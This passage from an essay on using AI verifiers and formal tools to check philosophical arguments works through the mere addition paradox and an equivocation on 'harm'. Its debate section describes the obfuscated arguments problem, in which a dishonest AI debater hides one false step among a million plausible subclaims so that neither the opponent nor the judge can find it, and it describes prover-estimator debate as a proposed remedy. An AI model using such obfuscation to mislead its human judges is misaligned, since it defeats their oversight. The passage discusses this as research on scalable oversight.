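3. So B is not worse than A.

Many people nevertheless judge that A is better than B, since everyone in A has a better life. Repeating the argument makes the problem worse. If each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's quality of life by a fifth, ten rounds lead to 102,400 people with a quality of life of about 0.11, and 20 rounds lead to about 105 million people at about 0.01. Parfit called the end point the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much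 larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

In *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, Rocché lists four conflicting principles: mere addition doesn't make things worse, B is better than A+, "better than" is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z), and the repugnant conclusion is false. Each principle has critics, or there is at least a possible way to reject it.

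The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) explains that the first step fails under average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average well-being. The average falls from 1.0 in A to 0.7 in A+, so A+ ranks as worse. But the theory also has the strange result that if everyone's life is terrible, adding people whose lives are slightly less terrible counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

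The second step is harder to reject, because B has higher total and average welfare than A+ and is also more equal. Someone who rejects it has to hold that losing the best lives can outweigh all three advantages.

Larry Temkin and others have proposed giving up transitivity. A could then be better than B even though B is better than A+ and A+ is at least as good as A. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* argues that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because similar paradoxes arise about what people ought to do, and these can be used to prove the original results without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

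Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. It treats Parfit's argument for it as a proof and argues that the intuition against it is among those we have most reason to revise. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) rejects the whole set-up on the grounds that nobody can put a number on what determines a person's quality of life.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agree that a theory of population ethics doesn't have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they disagree about the conclusion itself. According to *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for*, a post about their article, some believe it is true, some are unsure, and some think it makes no sense.

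A step-level verifier that has to identify the first wrong step must therefore favor one philosophical position over others. An average utilitarian would mark step 1, Temkin would mark step 3, and Huemer would report no error. ProcessBench dropped solutions on which its experts couldn't agree, and a philosophical benchmark that followed the same rule would drop this argument. A verifier trained on one philosopher's labels would learn to reproduce that philosopher's position.

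Checking steps separately also misses how the contradiction arises. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the common structure of such proofs as a cycle of outcomes, in which some principle requires each outcome to be better than the next. Each comparison can look right, and the contradiction appears only when the last outcome must also be better than the first.

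### When a word changes its meaning

Another kind of error lies between steps. The argument about the man with the ashes can be set out like this:

1. Breaking a promise is wrong only if it harms someone.
2. Nothing can harm the dead.
3. The man harmed nobody else.
4. So he did no wrong.

Premise 1 is most plausible if "harm" includes frustrating someone's wishes, but premise 2 is then doubtful, because the friend wanted her ashes scattered at sea. Premise 2 is most plausible if "harm" means causing suffering, but premise 1 is then doubtful, because betraying someone who never finds out can still seem wrong. A checker that gives each premise its most sensible reading therefore approves both, although no single meaning of "harm" makes both plausible.

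The remedy for a shift in a word's meaning is to write down one definition, substitute it for the word in every step, and judge the steps again. Verifiers' training data may not teach them to do this. Zeng and colleagues planted 73,829 errors in sound reasoning chains. The five types of error were contradictions, irrelevant information, false facts, false assumptions and misreadings of the question, and none was a change in a word's meaning. Training on the planted errors made no significant difference overall.

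The mere addition paradox contains a subtler example. Step 1 states that A+ is *not worse* than A, which is easily misread as *at least as good*. The two differ if some outcomes can't be ranked against each other. A seaside holiday may be neither better nor worse than one in the mountains, and this may remain true if the seaside holiday is slightly rainier, even though the extra rain makes it worse.

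With the weaker reading, the first round of the argument holds. If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, which contradicts step 1. A second round likewise shows that the next population, C, is not worse than B. But it doesn't follow that C is not worse than A. The rainier seaside holiday is not worse than the mountains, and the mountains are not worse than the sunnier seaside holiday, yet the rainier one is worse than the sunnier one. To reach the repugnant conclusion, the argument needs "at least as good" in every round. Someone who grants only "not worse" still has to explain why A seems better than B, but can stop the argument before it reaches lives barely worth living.

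### Long arguments that hide an error

Sometimes a critic knows that an argument contains an error but can't find it. Barnes (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It came up in research on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

Suppose one debater claims that a very large number is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and the other debater knows it isn't prime because a quick test shows this without finding the factors. The first debater splits the claim into a million smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor within a certain range. Together, the ranges cover everything from 2 up to the number's square root. Exactly one of these claims is false, but each looks almost certain, and the second debater can't identify the false one without factoring the number, which may be impossible in practice.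 The judge can't reject all arguments of this form, because an honest argument about an actual prime would look the same.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each of them a probability. The prover can challenge these estimates, and the debate continues with a challenged claim until it reaches something a human can judge. The estimator can therefore give an argument a low probability without locating the error. For example, if it gives 99% to each of 100 independent steps, the whole argument has a probability of about 37%.

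They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the overall result much. A long chain in which every step is essential isn't stable. For example, lowering each of the 100 estimates from 99% to 98% lowers the result from 37% to 13%. An argument with several independent lines of support would be more stable, which is another reason to prefer Peirce's cable to a chain. The method also relies on a human who can judge the smallest claims. In philosophy, these may include the claim that breaking a promise is wrong only if it harms someone. If the debate ends at such a claim, it has identified the disagreement but hasn't settled it.

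### Checking validity by computer

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A computer can check this reliably once someone has written the argument in a formal language. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, did this for the mere addition paradox. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, and entered three claims:

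- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A.
- B is better than A+.

They defined these comparisons in terms of what is permissible. For example, "A+ is at least as good as A" means that if one of the two has to be the case, A+ is permissible. An automatic prover derived a contradiction when they added transitivity, but another tool found a model in which all three claims are true once they removed it.

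Parent and Benzmüller also tried weakening transitivity instead of abandoning it. One weaker condition forbids only cycles, in which each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first. The three claims can all hold under this condition if A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A and A+ are equally good. They write that philosophers had generally overlooked this solution.

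Another condition requires "better than" to be transitive, but not "at least as good as". Under two of the three sets of rules tested, the computer reported that the claims were consistent with this condition, even though it would seem to make A better than A+ and so bring the contradiction back. The condition applies to single possible worlds, while the three claims compare statements, and a statement such as "population A exists" can be true in many worlds. A user who overlooked this difference would misunderstand a correct result.

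The translation therefore needs as much checking as the proof. Parent and Benzmüller's second claim is the stronger version of Parfit's first step. They argue that A+ is not worse than A and so is at least as good, which assumes that the two can be ranked. The computer doesn't check this inference, because they make it before the formal version begins. Aunt Dahlia's argument would also pass a validity check, since the dispute is over whether its second premise is purely factual.

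Many philosophical arguments don't aim at validity. They offer defeasible reasons, which are good reasons that further information can overturn. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on formal puzzles about such arguments, using a program to work out which claims survive all the objections. Its system includes three kinds of attack, which also apply to the ashes case. A critic can attack a premise, for example by denying that only harm makes a broken promise wrong. A critic can attack the conclusion by giving a separate reason to think the man did wrong. A critic can also attack an inference. The fact that nobody found out is some reason to think nobody else was harmed, but it no longer supports that conclusion if the family missed a ceremony they would have wanted to attend.

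The benchmark has 1,440 puzzles of 12 types, one of which is to translate a description in plain, restricted English into the formal system. Qwen3.8-27B fully solved 39.2% of the puzzles and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 57.5% on the simplest third of the levels to 35.0% on the most complex. Models that were good at translating were not always good at working out which claims survive. This weakness matters less in practice, because a program can work that out once a model has written a correct translation. Translating a real philosophical essay is much harder than translating these descriptions, so a person should compare every formal premise with the original sentence.

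### Finding the premise in dispute

Two readers can often find out which premise accounts for their disagreement, even when nobody can say which premise is false. Suppose both accept that the argument about the ashes is valid and agree on what "harm" means. Each then estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the second reader's overall probability after adopting the first reader's estimate for that premise alone.

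| Premise | First reader | Second reader | Second reader's total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken promise is wrong only if it harms someone | 90% | 30% | 65% |
| The man did not harm his dead friend | 90% | 80% | 24% |
| He harmed nobody else | 90% | 90% | 22% |
| All three | 73% | 22% | |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the first premise, so the readers can stop arguing about whether the dead have interests and look for cases that test whether a harmless betrayal can be wrong. Any figures with a large gap in the first row and small gaps elsewhere would support the same conclusion.

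A model can help by listing the premises, writing the strongest case for each side, and naming the premise each side would give up first. The probabilities it assigns to the premises are less reliable. The models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment were almost as confident in wrong reasoning chains as in right ones, and several samples from one model may all overrate the same premise. Comparing the probabilities assigned by people who are known to disagree is more informative.

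The list of premises may also omit the disputed assumption. Someone who thinks quality of life can't be measured would have no particular premise of the mere addition argument to rate as less probable, because they object to the table of numbers. Before giving any probabilities, each side should say whether it accepts the terms in which the premises are written.
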